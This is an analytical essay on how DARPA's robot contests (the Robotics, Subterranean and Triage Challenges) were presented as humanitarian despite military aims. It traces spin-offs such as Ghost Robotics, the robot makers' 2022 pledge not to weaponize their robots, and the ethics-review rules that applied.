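DARPA's description of the contest became more purely humanitarian as the audience shifted from applicants to the public. In 2014 the agency's own program page still included the sentence about the strategic plan. DARPA left the plan out of the home and overview pages of the separate contest website, which spectators were more likely to visit. There it said the purpose was to help people respond to "natural and man-made disasters", which it hoped would reduce casualties. After the finals, DARPA wrote on the site that it had launched the contest in response to a humanitarian need that Fukushima had made clear, although in 2012 it had cited the military's mission first.

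The contest website named DARPA, so visitors would have known that a military agency was paying, but it did not give the military's reasons. The agency's officials sometimes mentioned purposes other than disaster relief. When Pratt explained in March 2015 why foreign governments might want to cooperate, his examples were "disaster response and homeland security" (DARPA, 2015).

Reporters also discussed possible military uses for the robots. The Verge's *Should a robot decide when to kill?*, about the 2013 trials, reported that DARPA hoped such robots would one day defuse roadside bombs and watch over dangerous areas, as well as help after disasters. Defense One's *Will DARPA's Disaster Robots Ever Go to War?* raised the question in its title. Roll Call's *Military Robotics Competition Raises Questions on War Applications* quoted a Washington Post article in which the organizers insisted that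 the robots were for humanitarian purposes, while officials acknowledged possible uses from care of the elderly to soldiering.

These are a few of many articles, and some are about the controversy itself, so they overstate how skeptical the coverage was overall. Still, they are very different from the disaster-response headline about Oregon State's swarm study. People more readily accept a civilian description of a study of an operator's workload than of a humanoid robot from the Pentagon, which invites the suspicion that it is a soldier.

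### The argument over motive

Mark Gubrud, a physicist who had called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 1988, went to the Florida trials to warn people about such weapons. He told The Verge that DARPA was trying to present the contest as disaster response but "everybody knows what the real interest is". In his view, the dream was to send robots into urban combat so that soldiers would not die there. He confronted DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, and tried to get her to admit that the agency was developing autonomous weapons. She told The Verge only that "we're part of the Defense Department" and that the agency invests in things it thinks will matter for national security.

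Peter Singer, a strategist and the author of a book on robots in war, aimed his criticism more at the researchers. In an NPR report on the website of KUNC, a Colorado public radio station, he said that scientists too often "try and kid themselves" that they have nothing to do with war because their own project isn't a weapon. He gave the example of a researcher with a Navy contract for a robot that plays baseball, and asked whether tracking a fly ball might be like tracking a missile.

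In the same report, the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh made the argument most concretely. He said that a robot that can drive an ordinary car, climb a ladder and work a jackhammer can also handle an AK-47 and the controls of conventional military machines. DARPA's solicitation had asked for exactly this general ability with human tools and vehicles, so his point does not depend on DARPA having hidden motives.

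Pratt conceded much of this. In his 2013 article he wrote that the contest would not develop lethal or fully autonomous systems, but that some of its technology might end up in them. He said the same of factory robots and robots for the elderly. The Verge's *Darpa robotics challenge 2015 winners* reports that he did not rule out military applications and preferred to call the robots general-purpose tools. In *Man behind Darpa's robotics challenge*, Thielman (2015) asked Pratt how DARPA had chosen this branch of science. Pratt said that robotics could apply to "all areas", then talked about logistics and put the cost of keeping one American soldier overseas at $750,000 to $1 million. He insisted that this had nothing to do with the battlefield, though supplying soldiers in dangerous places had also been the reason for the driving races.

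In Defense One's *Here's What The Military's Top Roboticist Is Afraid Of* (2015), an interview shortly before he left the agency, he opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, at least for the time being, because people first needed to learn what was possible. He also thought that humans would remain the best judges of when to fire for years to come, except in special cases such as shooting down missiles. His opposition to a ban is a view about regulation and doesn't show that he designed the contest with weapons in mind, though a reader who already distrusts the humanitarian description could take it as confirmation.

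Both sides agreed that the robots' abilities could transfer to war and that DARPA spent the money for national security. They disagreed about whether disaster relief was the contest's purpose or only how it was presented. The public documents support Pratt's narrower claim that DARPA meant the contest to produce rescue robots, because the tasks, scoring and stated motive are all consistent with that aim. They also support Gubrud and Singer's broader point about military relevance, since DARPA funds work it expects to matter to the military and proposals had to be relevant to that mission. Proving Gubrud's stronger claim, that urban combat was the ultimate reason for the contest, would require internal planning documents, and he offered none.

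### What became of the robots and teams

Events in the first years after the trials favored Pratt's position. Google bought both Schaft and Boston Dynamics in 2013 and, according to Thielman, told the Defense Department that it would not sell to it. DARPA had paid Boston Dynamics $10 million for eight robots for the contest. When Thielman raised some officers' annoyance about Google's decision, Pratt answered that the agency was happy for a company to commercialize the technology, even if defense could not buy the result. DARPA stated that it had never planned to continue the contest after the finals, and it held no second one. An agency that urgently wanted humanoid soldiers would probably have fought harder to keep its supplier.

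Pratt also told Thielman that he expected commercial sales to drive down the cost of the technology and the military to later take back a specialized version, as it had with cellphones and some aircraft.

The US Army is now looking for commercial robots and parts that it can adapt for military use, rather than paying for years of basic engineering. *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers* (Hepburn, 2025) announced a contest for "prototype militarized humanoids" that could work alongside soldiers, with up to $490,000 in prizes and up to $1.25 million in follow-on awards. These sums are much smaller than DARPA's. The Army's intended missions include reconnaissance, bomb disposal and logistics, according to *Army xTechHumanoid Competition Highlights Aptima's Fully Autonomous Robot Mobility Research* (2026).

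The Army received 103 proposals and picked ten finalists, nine of which demonstrated their technology at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September 2026. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Військові США обрали найкращих бойових роботів-гуманоїдів* (2026), lists the five winners from the military's announcement. One is IHMC, the institute that came second in Pomona. Its entry is a humanoid with ballistic protection, impact-resistant joints, and software that combines AI with human control for dangerous tasks. The other four make power systems, fingertip sensors or control software.

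In 2014, after the Florida trials, Doug Stephen, a software engineer at IHMC, told The Verge that "no one wants to hear that they're building a weapon". He also admitted that the skills his team was teaching its robot could carry over to the battlefield, and that anything could be weaponized. Twelve years later, his institute has an armored humanoid in an Army contest. Armor does not make the robot a weapon, and the Army says the aim is partly to keep soldiers out of danger. But the entry is the strongest evidence for the critics' forecast, because it directly connects one of DARPA's best rescue teams to a battlefield machine.

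The new contest is weaker evidence about what DARPA intended in 2012, since a different part of the military set it up more than a decade later, after companies had begun to sell humanoids. It also suggests that the two sides' forecasts were never very different. Pratt and Gubrud both expected the technology to return to the military, though Pratt welcomed this and Gubrud feared it.

Humanoids are still some way from front-line use. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選貏家 推進人形科技軍事探索* (2026) reports that the military group behind the contest will next work on the power and energy limits that could hold back deployment. Pratt had made the same complaint about the robots at the 2013 trials, which were powered through cords.

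### Would the researchers have refused weapons work?

Critics of civilian framing often claim that it recruits people who would turn down an openly military project. The best evidence for this in the Robotics Challenge comes from Pratt, who wrote that some teams were "sensitive about accepting Defense Department funding" and that DARPA had worked hard with those teams in particular to be honest about the dual-use nature of the technology. So reluctant researchers did take part, but by his account they had already heard about the military uses and were not misled. No team member's account of those conversations is available to check his.

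Other researchers' reasons were more mundane. In Servo Magazine's *DARPA interviews*, a member of the IHMC team explained that the institute depends on outside grants, and that few funded programs matched its interest in walking robots and human-machine interfaces as closely as the Challenge did. Alexander Leonessa, a mechanical engineer at Virginia Tech, told Defense One that he wasn't interested in developing robots for military objectives, and suggested that robots could soon do simpler jobs such as counting buried mines. Nourbakhsh, one of the few academic roboticists who had avoided military money, saw the good a rescue robot might do but was still wary of the contest.

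A rough comparison of the contests shows that organizers don't need humanitarian language to fill one. Carnegie Mellon entered the driving races, which had a military purpose, and the Army's humanoid contest drew 103 proposals while advertising "militarized humanoids." Defense contractors also worked on disaster robots. Lockheed Martin reached the Pomona finals, and Raytheon was among the first teams DARPA chose to fund. Humanitarian language may still affect who enters. Some universities and funders abroad have rules against military research, so the 11 foreign teams at Pomona are the natural place to look for this effect, but the list of entrants doesn't show who would have stayed away from an openly military contest.

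Two American surveys published after the contest covered technical workers' attitudes to military AI. In a survey of AI professionals in American industry, published in 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more respondents felt positive or neutral about Defense Department AI work than felt negative. In a survey published in 2022 by RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military, software engineers considered scenarios with different military uses of AI. They were comfortable with many of the uses, but noticeably less so when AI would help to kill people.

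On this evidence, a humanitarian purpose could well win over some people who would refuse to work on weapons. But an engineer who accepts a rescue robot and refuses a targeting system is judging two different machines, which doesn't show how that engineer would respond to civilian framing, where one machine is described in two ways. The surveys covered software and AI workers, who may think differently from university roboticists. Both surveys also came out before the Army began looking to buy humanoid robots, and opinion may have moved in either direction since.

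### Which checks could the disaster label have avoided?

The solicitation is unusually helpful here because it contains both the disaster scenario and DARPA's rules on human subjects, publication and export.

Military funding made the rules for research on human subjects stricter. A funded team that wanted to do such research needed approval from its institutional review board, which DARPA expected to take one to three months, and then from a Defense Department headquarters, which could take another three to six months. Teams could not spend DARPA's money on the research until they had both approvals. The second review was required because the Defense Department funded the work, so presenting it as disaster relief made no difference.

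Self-funded teams had no award, so they did not take on these conditions. KAIST, for example, could compete for $2 million without signing DARPA's funding terms. Whether a team was bound by the conditions depended on the track it chose, and this would have been equally true if DARPA had called the contest a test of robot infantry.

The publication rules depended mainly on the budget code and the place of work. Research under code 6.1 counted as fundamental regardless of location, and applied research under 6.2 counted if it was done on a university campus. DARPA would restrict publication of 6.2 work done elsewhere and of all 6.3 work. A company writing software for a disaster robot under 6.2 would therefore have needed DARPA's permission to publish, despite the humanitarian purpose, while a professor doing the same work on campus would not.

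The clearest place in the contest's rules where the rescue label could have weakened oversight was the provision on restricting research. DARPA could restrict even campus research if the work was highly likely to disclose "performance characteristics of military systems" that were unique and critical to defense. An official would more easily reach that conclusion about a machine labeled a military system than about one labeled a rescue robot, even if the joints and software were the same. This remains only a possibility, since no example has come to light of an official deciding a case this way. DARPA also called such restrictions rare and exceptional, so an openly military version of the same unarmed prototype might well have escaped them too.

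DARPA's standard contract clause required contractors to follow both sets of U.S. export-control rules, the ITAR and the EAR, and specified that this duty existed with or without the clause, so the disaster label gave no exemption. Pratt wrote in 2013 that each of the seven software teams had bought an Atlas or received one through DARPA, and one of those teams came from Hong Kong University. A humanoid that grew out of an Army program thus went to a university in a Chinese territory. If the sale or loan needed a license, the application would show whether officials had treated Atlas as a military item and whether the rescue purpose counted in its favor. It would be better evidence of the disaster label's effect than anything in the contest's public record.

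Gubrud cared most about a different check, a November 2012 Defense Department directive that requires internal reviews before the military can use certain autonomous weapons. The directive did not apply to the contest robots because they carried no weapons. It also would not have applied to an unarmed robot that DARPA openly described as a military scout or porter. No rule in 2012 required anyone funding a robot that could use any human tool to consider that it could also use a rifle.

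## The DARPA Subterranean Challenge and two University of Pennsylvania spin-offs

DARPA held its next large robot contest, the Subterranean Challenge, underground from 2017 to 2021, and presented it from the start as useful to both soldiers and rescuers. A University of Pennsylvania team entered with robot dogs from Ghost Robotics and drones from Exyn Technologies, two companies that had grown out of Penn's robotics laboratory. In October 2021, Ghost's robot appeared at a military conference with a rifle on its back. Exyn published a policy against weaponization, but the policy was gone from its website by March 2026, after the company had founded a defense subsidiary.

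### How the contest worked

Robots had to explore places their teams had never seen and report what they found. DARPA (2017) planned three preliminary rounds, called circuits, one each in man-made tunnels, urban spaces such as transit systems, and natural caves. The final would combine all three environments. Teams could enter real robots in the Systems competition or software for simulated robots in the Virtual competition. As in the Robotics Challenge, DARPA funded some teams and others funded themselves.

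DARPA placed objects along the course, and teams earned a point for each one they identified correctly and located to within five meters. The objects listed on DARPA's *SubT* page include cellphones, backpacks, drills, fire extinguishers, rooms filled with gas and mannequins representing survivors. Each team could submit only a fixed number of reports, which discouraged guessing. Radio works badly underground, so the robots had to make many decisions without a human operator.

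Eight teams brought robots to the final, held in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, in September 2021. DARPA had funded six of them (DARPA, 2021). The other two, Coordinated Robotics and Robotika, funded themselves, and Coordinated Robotics included a California middle school. The prizes for real robots were $2 million, $1 million and $500,000. CERBERUS, a group of American and European universities and companies, won, according to the Department of War's *DARPA Hosts Subterranean Challenge to Benefit Warfighters*. Penn's team did not reach the final.

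### The same contest in different words

The trade outlet C4ISRNET covered the contest in 2018 as preparation for tunnel warfare. It quoted Bob Hastie, an adviser at the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, who asked entrants to imagine "a Dr. Evil on your team", meaning someone underground who wants to keep the robots out. Shortly after the first circuit, held at a test mine near Pittsburgh, Brockmeier (2019) wrote about Penn's team for a university audience in *Robots to the Rescue*. The table compares these two accounts with those of DARPA and the Defense Department.

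| Date | Writer | Military uses | Civilian uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | DARPA, launch announcement | Help for "warfighters" who can't see what lies below | Help for emergency responders |
| 2018 | C4ISRNET | Tunnels like those of the Islamic State; sites hiding weapons of mass destruction | None |
| November 2019 | Brockmeier, for Penn | None | A subway tunnel after a fire; a mine with trapped workers |
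| May 2021 | DARPA, list of finalists | "time-sensitive combat operations" | "disaster response scenarios" |
| September 2021 | Defense Department, report on the final | "active combat operations" | Disaster response |
| After the final | DARPA, program page | Help for "military" first responders | Collapsed mines, earthquakes, lost cavers |

DARPA mentioned both soldiers and civilians every time, but its program page leans toward rescue. All three of the page's example scenarios are rescues, and it describes soldiers as a kind of first responder. In 2017 DARPA wanted robots to "map, navigate, and search" underground spaces. The program page added "exploit", which in military usage can mean collecting intelligence from a site. Fred Kennedy, the director of the DARPA office in charge, had already spoken in the launch announcement of advances that could let people "explore and exploit" such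 places.

Brockmeier left out the military purpose, though she gave DARPA's full name, including the word "Defense". The omission does not look like university policy. Penn Today's *For Philly Tech Week, a showcase for cutting-edge robots*, written during the contest, mentions "doing reconnaissance for a military unit" as one possible job for Penn's legged robots.

Her story also describes the event accurately. DARPA's published scoring rules include no enemy, so Hastie's Dr. Evil never became part of the test. The team, called PLUTO, sent Ghost's robot dogs into the mine to look for backpacks and dummies. The robots passed data to one another in a "bucket brigade" because radio signals could not reach the surface. Some fell over but kept detecting objects. One student on the project also worked at Ghost. The students could read DARPA's launch announcement, so they could hardly have been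 misled about the sponsor's interest, though readers of the university's story could have been.

### Ghost Robotics before and after the mine

Ghost had military ties from the start. Its technical founders, Avik De and Gavin Kenneally, were doctoral students of the roboticist Daniel Koditschek in Penn's GRASP Lab (General Robotics, Automation, Sensing and Perception). The Air Force, Navy and Army paid for much of their doctoral work, according to Digital Trends' *Meet Ghost Robotics, the Boston Dynamics of combat bots*, a 2020 profile built around an interview with the company's chief executive, Jiren Parikh. Parikh met the two students in late 2015 and suggested that they sell to the military, which needed robots and could afford them.

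The company's first customer was Naval Special Warfare Command, which oversees the Navy SEALs, according to a Reuters investigation, *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026), and *In the GRASP of Death*, a feature in the Penn student publication 34th Street Magazine. Neither dates the contract, so it could have come before or after the mine in 2019. However, the company chose a military market at about the time it was founded.

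By 2020 Ghost was demonstrating its Vision 60 robot to the Air Force as a guard for parked aircraft. Parikh told Digital Trends that killer robots weren't on the company's road map and that no government had ever raised the idea of using its robots as weapons. In October 2021, a few weeks after the Louisville final, the robot appeared at an Army association's conference in Washington with another company's remote-controlled rifle. The War Zone reported that the rifle had an advertised range of 1,200 meters. Parikh now said that if customers needed a weapon on the robot, "we're happy for them to do that". The local news site Billy Penn later reprinted the remark. Both of his statements, made about a year apart, could have been true at the time.

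Most American military use since then has been unarmed, as far as the public record shows. In 2023 Kenneally, by then chief executive, told a House subcommittee that the robots guarded eight Air Force bases. He suggested that thermal cameras could find migrants near the border before they died of heat. His prepared testimony did not mention weapons. That summer, Army officials were exploring whether to mount the service's new infantry rifle on a Vision 60 (Roaten, 2023). Kenneally later told the defense publisher Janes that the US military still had no formal requirement for robot dogs. Ghost has shipped about 1,000 Vision 60s, mostly to military and government customers for surveillance and search.

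The evidence on Israel's use of the robots varies in strength. Ghost Robotics (2022) listed Israel among the governments that had adopted its robots, a year before the war in Gaza. Billy Penn, citing the newspaper Haaretz, reported in 2024 that Israeli troops were using the dogs in Gaza to search buildings and tunnels and to carry a small drone called the Rooster. It added that news reports did not show them carrying weapons there. 34th Street Magazine describes a 2023 Israeli television segment in which the dogs fire assault rifles, but that doesn't establish armed use in combat. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2025), Penn's student newspaper, said it could not confirm that the Israeli military used Ghost's robots at all.

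### Koditschek's letter

In November 2021 Koditschek wrote to Ghost's chief executive and published the letter. He objected to the company's "active partnership toward the creation of an armed quadruped", said that it damaged his reputation, and asked the company to remove his name and his lab's from its website and publicity. The longest extracts are in Action Network's *Petition to Shut Down Ghost Robotics*, a campaign page against the company. Koditschek wrote that there were persuasive arguments for describing autonomous swarms of hundreds of armed robots as weapons of mass destruction. 34th Street Magazine overstates this by saying that he called the robots weapons of mass destruction.

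He also warned that military technology often reaches police forces that existing law may not adequately restrain. Steinberg (2026), in *Philly's Robot Dogs Are Here. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, describes police using an unarmed robot. In August 2025, police in Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania, rammed a Vision 60 into the back door of a house where an armed suspect was holding out, and the distraction helped officers get in safely.

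The letter had little effect on the company. A year later, in its public response to a patent lawsuit from Boston Dynamics, Ghost still advertised that its founders had studied under "the esteemed Prof. Dan Koditschek". The GRASP Lab website lists De as an adjunct associate professor at Penn and as Ghost's chief science officer.

Koditschek has since changed his mind about the company. He told 34th Street Magazine that he was "quite comfortable with the Ghost Robotics position", because the firm can't control what military laboratories do with its machines, just as carmakers can't control what the military does with cars. The comparison works for a customer who buys a robot and later adds a gun, but less well for the 2021 conference, since his own complaint then was that Ghost had entered a partnership to create the armed version. He is still horrified by the use of robots in war and thinks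 democratic government has to set the limits. The Baffler's *War Machine Learning* describes him moderating a 2024 conference discussion on autonomous weapons and repeatedly asking a panel with military and intelligence backgrounds about the speed of decisions.

Koditschek said he had once believed he didn't need to worry about the implications of his research, and called this "an error on my part". His account bears on the claim by Widder and colleagues that the basic research label shelters scientists from moral questions. It is one man's recollection, but it is direct evidence of an attitude that could only be inferred from the grant calls.

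### The grants

Koditschek estimates that about 85% of the support he has received in his career came from the Department of Defense. The National Science Foundation funded all of his work when he took his first faculty post in 1983, and he received his first defense grant in 1996, so the military share since then must be higher. 34th Street Magazine puts his defense grants since 2017 at just over $10 million. Vijay Kumar, the dean of Penn's engineering school, whose drone research led to Exyn, received a $5.5 million defense grant in 2015 and $2.03 million since 2017.

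Koditschek depended so heavily on military money that a rescue story about the contest would not have fooled him. He knew who paid, but says he was surprised by how suddenly the machines became useful. He also says that very few robotics professors lack a close association with the Defense Department. Some manage to take no military funding, including Benjamin Kuipers, a University of Michigan computer scientist whom The Baffler interviewed. When Kuipers finished his thesis on mental maps in 1978, the only money he could find came from DARPA, which wanted smarter cruise missiles.

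Michael Horowitz, who directs Penn's global affairs institute and was a senior Pentagon official in 2023 and 2024, defends the arrangement. He told 34th Street Magazine that anyone at Penn building a weapon is "not doing it on Penn's time", and that students gain directly from defense money through summer jobs and thesis projects. His claim about weapons is consistent with the 2021 case, in which another company made the rifle. But the university's time and the company's were less separate than his remark implies. De (2017) listed himself on one curriculum vitae as both a postdoctoral fellow in Koditschek's lab and Ghost's co-founder.

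### Exyn's policy

Exyn builds drones that navigate on their own and make three-dimensional maps, and sells them mainly to mining, oil and construction companies. The company previously said on a policy page on its website that it did not support "the weaponization of our autonomous systems" and opposed fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2025 Exyn began to explore defense work and created a subsidiary called Range. The policy page was no longer accessible by 29 March 2026.

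Ben Williams, Exyn's chief operating officer, told 34th Street Magazine that the subsidiary was for government customers, not specifically for defense, and that the company's position on weapons was unchanged in practice. Range, however, describes itself as "focused exclusively on defense" and promises on its website to advance "the future of robotic warfare". Mapping a tunnel for soldiers is different from arming a drone, so Williams may be right that Exyn isn't pursuing weapons. It is unclear why the page went offline, but customers, employees and the public can no longer hold the company to a published statement.

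Critics describe a pattern in which a civilian company moves toward military work. Exyn fits it better than Ghost, which was openly military and whose robot was fitted with a rifle. On the evidence so far, Exyn has not armed anything.

### The robot makers' pledge of 2022

In October 2022, a year after the armed dog appeared, Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) broke the news of a pledge by Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the six companies promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to support anyone else who did.

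The letter's commitments were limited. The signers would review customers' plans only "when possible", and they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves. Task & Purpose, a military news site, pointed out that some signers, including Boston Dynamics, had first developed their robots with U.S. military funding.

Ghost did not sign. In *Robots in the Real World*, it applauded the spirit of the letter but objected that the letter never defines "general purpose". Ghost argued that elected governments should set policy on armed robots, and cited the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons as an example of such policy. Kenneally was blunter in a statement to 34th Street Magazine, saying that support for American and allied customers "may mean weaponized payloads" that keep service members out of harm's way. The criticism of the wording is fair,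 but as a seller, Ghost also benefits if only its customers set the limits.

Unitree has been the hardest test of the pledge. In 2025 China's military released a video of a robot dog carrying an automatic rifle, with the Unitree logo visible on the machine. Unitree denies selling to the military, and Kharon, a research firm that tracks sanctions risks, found no proof that it had. Kharon could not establish how the army got the robots, but it did find that Unitree had sold to universities with close military ties. One of them, North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after the pledge, that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology", a use that a review of customers ought to catch. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the armed machines have kept appearing, most recently in joint drills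 in Mongolia.

In 2023 US Marines also fixed a rocket launcher to a Unitree robot dog for an exercise. In June 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies, and in July the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of future models of foreign-made walking robots.

34th Street Magazine counts five of the six signers as having kept their word. That is plausible but depends on how broadly one reads "support". *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization*, a post on Open Robotics' own forum, points to an Army project that fitted its autonomy equipment to four of Boston Dynamics' Spot robots for use with infantry. The equipment was a sensor package, not a weapon, so the project doesn't break the pledge as written.

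### Which check could have caught it?

None of the checks in force at Penn depended on whether the university described the robots as rescuers, so no additional review would have begun if Brockmeier had written "reconnaissance" instead of "rescue". An ethics board protects human subjects, and the survivors in the mine were mannequins. Penn's rule against classified research on campus did not apply because the robot work was open.

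DARPA was not going to object to military use either, because it had announced a combat purpose. The Navy's contract with Ghost was military from the start. Sponsor review catches work that strays from what the sponsor wants, so it was unlikely to flag military use in these cases.

A university's shareholding gives it some influence over a start-up, but also an incentive not to restrict the company's defense work. Williams says that Penn often takes equity in a start-up and licenses technology to it, that it still holds a stake in Exyn, and that Kumar owns stock as well. Both gain if Exyn does well out of defense contracts. A minority shareholder can rarely forbid a product, and a South Korean arms maker, now called LIG Defense & Aerospace, took control of Ghost by buying 60% of the company for about $240 million. It isn't clear from the coverage whether Penn ever held shares in Ghost. The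 Penn Center for Innovation, the university's technology-transfer office, lists Ghost in a program for start-ups built on Penn technology.

Ghost also rented offices at Pennovation Works, a Penn site. Protesters collected more than 3,000 signatures for a petition against the university's ties to the company. In January 2025 Ghost announced that it was leaving, saying it needed more space. It moved across the city to the Navy Yard and kept the same product and customers.

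The university's license is the best place to restrict weapons. When a university licenses an invention to a company, it can limit the permitted uses, and a clause against fitting weapons would apply to the product whether the robot had been called a rescuer, a guard or a piece of basic research. If Penn's agreement with Ghost had included such a clause, worded to cover partnerships with gun makers, Penn could have enforced it after the October 2021 display. Koditschek would have had more to rely on than a request to take down his name. The same clause in Exyn's license would have outlasted the company's policy page. Coverage of the two companies doesn't quote their agreements with Penn, so the agreements may contain unreported limits.

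Such a clause has limits. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities can own what they invent with federal money, but the government keeps a free license to use the inventions. The Army could therefore ask another contractor to build the armed version. A company whose first customer is the SEALs might also decline to sign, or design its next robot without the licensed parts. Boston Dynamics' terms of use similarly forbid weapons, according to the Daily Dot, yet in 2021 an artists' collective mounted a paintball gun on one of the company's Spot robots and let strangers fire it over the internet. Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) acknowledges that software released under permissive licenses is hard to restrict later.

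Licenses also don't cover what researchers have already published. Martina found that Unitree's successful robot dogs drew on work the Army had funded at Penn, MIT and elsewhere between 2010 and 2020. Penn researchers, including Kenneally, had removed the heavy central gearboxes and put motors in the legs, which helped the robots sense the ground. Unitree's founder cited Kenneally's paper in his 2016 master's thesis. A later MIT robot, the Mini Cheetah, has almost the same dimensions as Unitree's Go series, according to Ben Katz, who helped design it. Unitree says it developed its motors and controllers independently, and Martina found nothing underhanded, because the Army's researchers had published their results. None of the American roboticists he interviewed wanted such work kept secret.

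## Ethics review and the DARPA Triage Challenge

The Subterranean Challenge used mannequins as survivors, so an ethics board had no human subjects to protect. The DARPA Triage Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2026, needed living people. Teams sent out drones and ground robots to find casualties and judge which of them a medic should treat first, and they could not test heartbeat sensors on mannequins without heartbeats. If a medical purpose brings defense research more ethics review, the effect should appear in this challenge.

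### What starts a review

Institutional review boards work under the Common Rule, a regulation that most federal agencies funding research on people, including the Defense Department, have adopted. A board first has to know whether a project has human subjects. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), the final rulebook for the robot teams, include the department's definition. Regardless of the research's purpose, a human subject is a living individual from whom a researcher gets information or specimens by intervening or interacting, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses.

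The Common Rule also limits what a board may weigh. Under section 46.111(a)(2), the risks to subjects must be reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. Board members should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. The regulation's example is an effect on public policy, but the wording is broad enough to cover weapons. If a university asked volunteers to hide in a wood while a drone learned to spot them, its board would ask about falling drones, consent and stored video. The board would not be responsible for considering whether an army might later use the drone to find and shoot people.

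This provision is lopsided because a board may not count later harm as a risk but may count the importance of the knowledge in the study's favor. People tend to judge importance by what the knowledge is good for, so describing a borderline study as rescue research could help it a little, while its potential military uses would not count against it. The effect is probably rare, because most robotics studies pose too little risk to volunteers for the decision to be close. But this is the one place in these rules where a flattering description could help a project through.

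Defense Department funding adds requirements to the usual ethics review, however the researchers describe their study. The 2020 version of the department's Instruction 3216.02 requires a department official to check an outside institution's ethics approval before any work with human subjects begins. Robotics Challenge teams had to allow three to six months for this kind of second review. The instruction also prohibits officers from pressing their subordinates to volunteer. A separate statute, section 980 of title 10, bars the department, with narrow exceptions, from paying for experiments on people who have not consented in advance. The Common Rule lets review boards waive consent more freely.

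### The contest

In its solicitation, DARPA (2022) asked for triage tools for mass casualty events "in both civilian and military settings". Its list of causes began with combat, followed by attacks on gatherings, accidents and natural disasters. Asked whether the focus would be mainly military or civilian, DARPA said there would be scenarios of both kinds. But Jeremy Pamplin (2026), the physician and retired Army colonel who manages the contest, lists the weaknesses of current triage under the heading of a Defense Department problem in a set of briefing slides, *DARPA Triage Challenge*.

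Triage means sorting the injured by urgency, and DARPA set one competition for each of its two stages. In the Systems Competition, robots made the first sort at the scene without touching anyone. Teams estimated heart rates from tiny changes in skin color on camera, detected breathing with infrared cameras or radar, and used loudspeakers to ask casualties questions. In the Data Competition, software used readings from real trauma patients to predict who would need life-saving treatment. The second task was hard. At the 2025 event, none of the nine teams reached 80% balanced accuracy in predicting from vital signs alone which patients would need blood products. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rate on patients who needed the treatment and on those who didn't.)

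DARPA planned to fund up to seven robot teams, paying about $2.25 million to a team that lasted all three years, and let others enter at their own expense. The University of Maryland's team, RoboScout, was funded. DARPA's *Advancing the Future of Triage* lists it third in 2024, with 73 points to first-place DART's 92.5, and second in 2025, again behind DART.

The robot final ran from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City in College Station, Texas, according to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*. Up to 12 teams could take part in four separate tests, called gates: finding casualties, sorting them quickly, identifying injuries, and measuring heart and breathing rates. The best four teams then worked alongside human medics, who entered the course five minutes after the robots. In this part, half of the score depended on how fast and accurately the robots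 located and sorted casualties, a fifth on how many severely injured people the medics treated in time, and the rest on evacuation decisions.

*DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes a simulated scene in which a tornado had just hit an open-air market. The 54 casualties were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, slumped in cars, or wandering about asking for help. RoboScout used custom-built drones and three Spot robot dogs from Boston Dynamics, one of the companies that pledged in 2022 not to arm their robots. DARPA gave RoboScout the $1.5 million grand prize and another team, DART, $500,000. DART had won three of the four gates and RoboScout only the vital signs gate, but the grand prize went to the team that saved the most simulated lives together with the medics.

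### How DARPA and Maryland described it

DARPA announced that the winners' technologies would save lives "on and off the battlefield", but at other times it did not mention the battlefield. In January, DARPA (2026) invited self-funded teams to join through a video titled "AI & Tech Redefining Crisis Response". In a March photo caption about RoboScout, DARPA (2026) described the goal as searching for survivors and extending the reach of first responders.

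The university's stories have the same slant. University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* introduces the contest through response teams with more casualties than they can handle. University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again* reports that the 2025 event included "two simulated disaster scenarios", an air crash by day and a convoy assault by night. DARPA's *Systems Competition* lists the same two courses as "C130 Crash" and "Night Ambush". The C-130 is a military transport plane, and few people would call an ambush a disaster scenario. But readers who got as far as "convoy assault" would have understood that the scenario was military, and both stories give DARPA's full name, which includes "Defense".

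The contest officially had both military and civilian purposes from the start, but its publicity often mentioned only the civilian one. DARPA's two earlier robot contests followed much the same pattern. Unlike them, the Triage Challenge had a large human-subjects component, so one can check whether the description affected the ethics review.

### Which parts needed approval

DARPA had to use actors because the contest's mannequins, which imitated breathing by expanding their chests, had no heartbeat that a sensor could detect from a distance. Each actor wore a chest band that recorded the heart's electrical signal and a strap that measured breathing, and the organizers tracked everyone's location and readings live to score the robots' estimates. A robot that films an actor, talks to her and estimates her pulse is gathering information about a living individual by interacting with her, which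 is what the definition describes.

The table shows what DARPA required of competitors in the 2026 rules.

| What the team wants to do | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| Record actors at workshops and contest events | Join the ethics protocol of DARPA's independent test team |
| Train on the test team's recordings of simulated casualties | The same |
| Train on the hospital data that DARPA supplies | None |
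| Collect or use any other data on human subjects, with DARPA funding | DARPA's approval |
| Collect or use any other data on human subjects, self-funded | Not allowed |

One ethics board reviewed the recording of actors for every team, and each team joined through a formal agreement with the department. As a result, a dozen universities and companies did not each have to write a protocol, the plan an ethics board approves, for recording the same actors. It also meant that they all relied on one committee's judgment.

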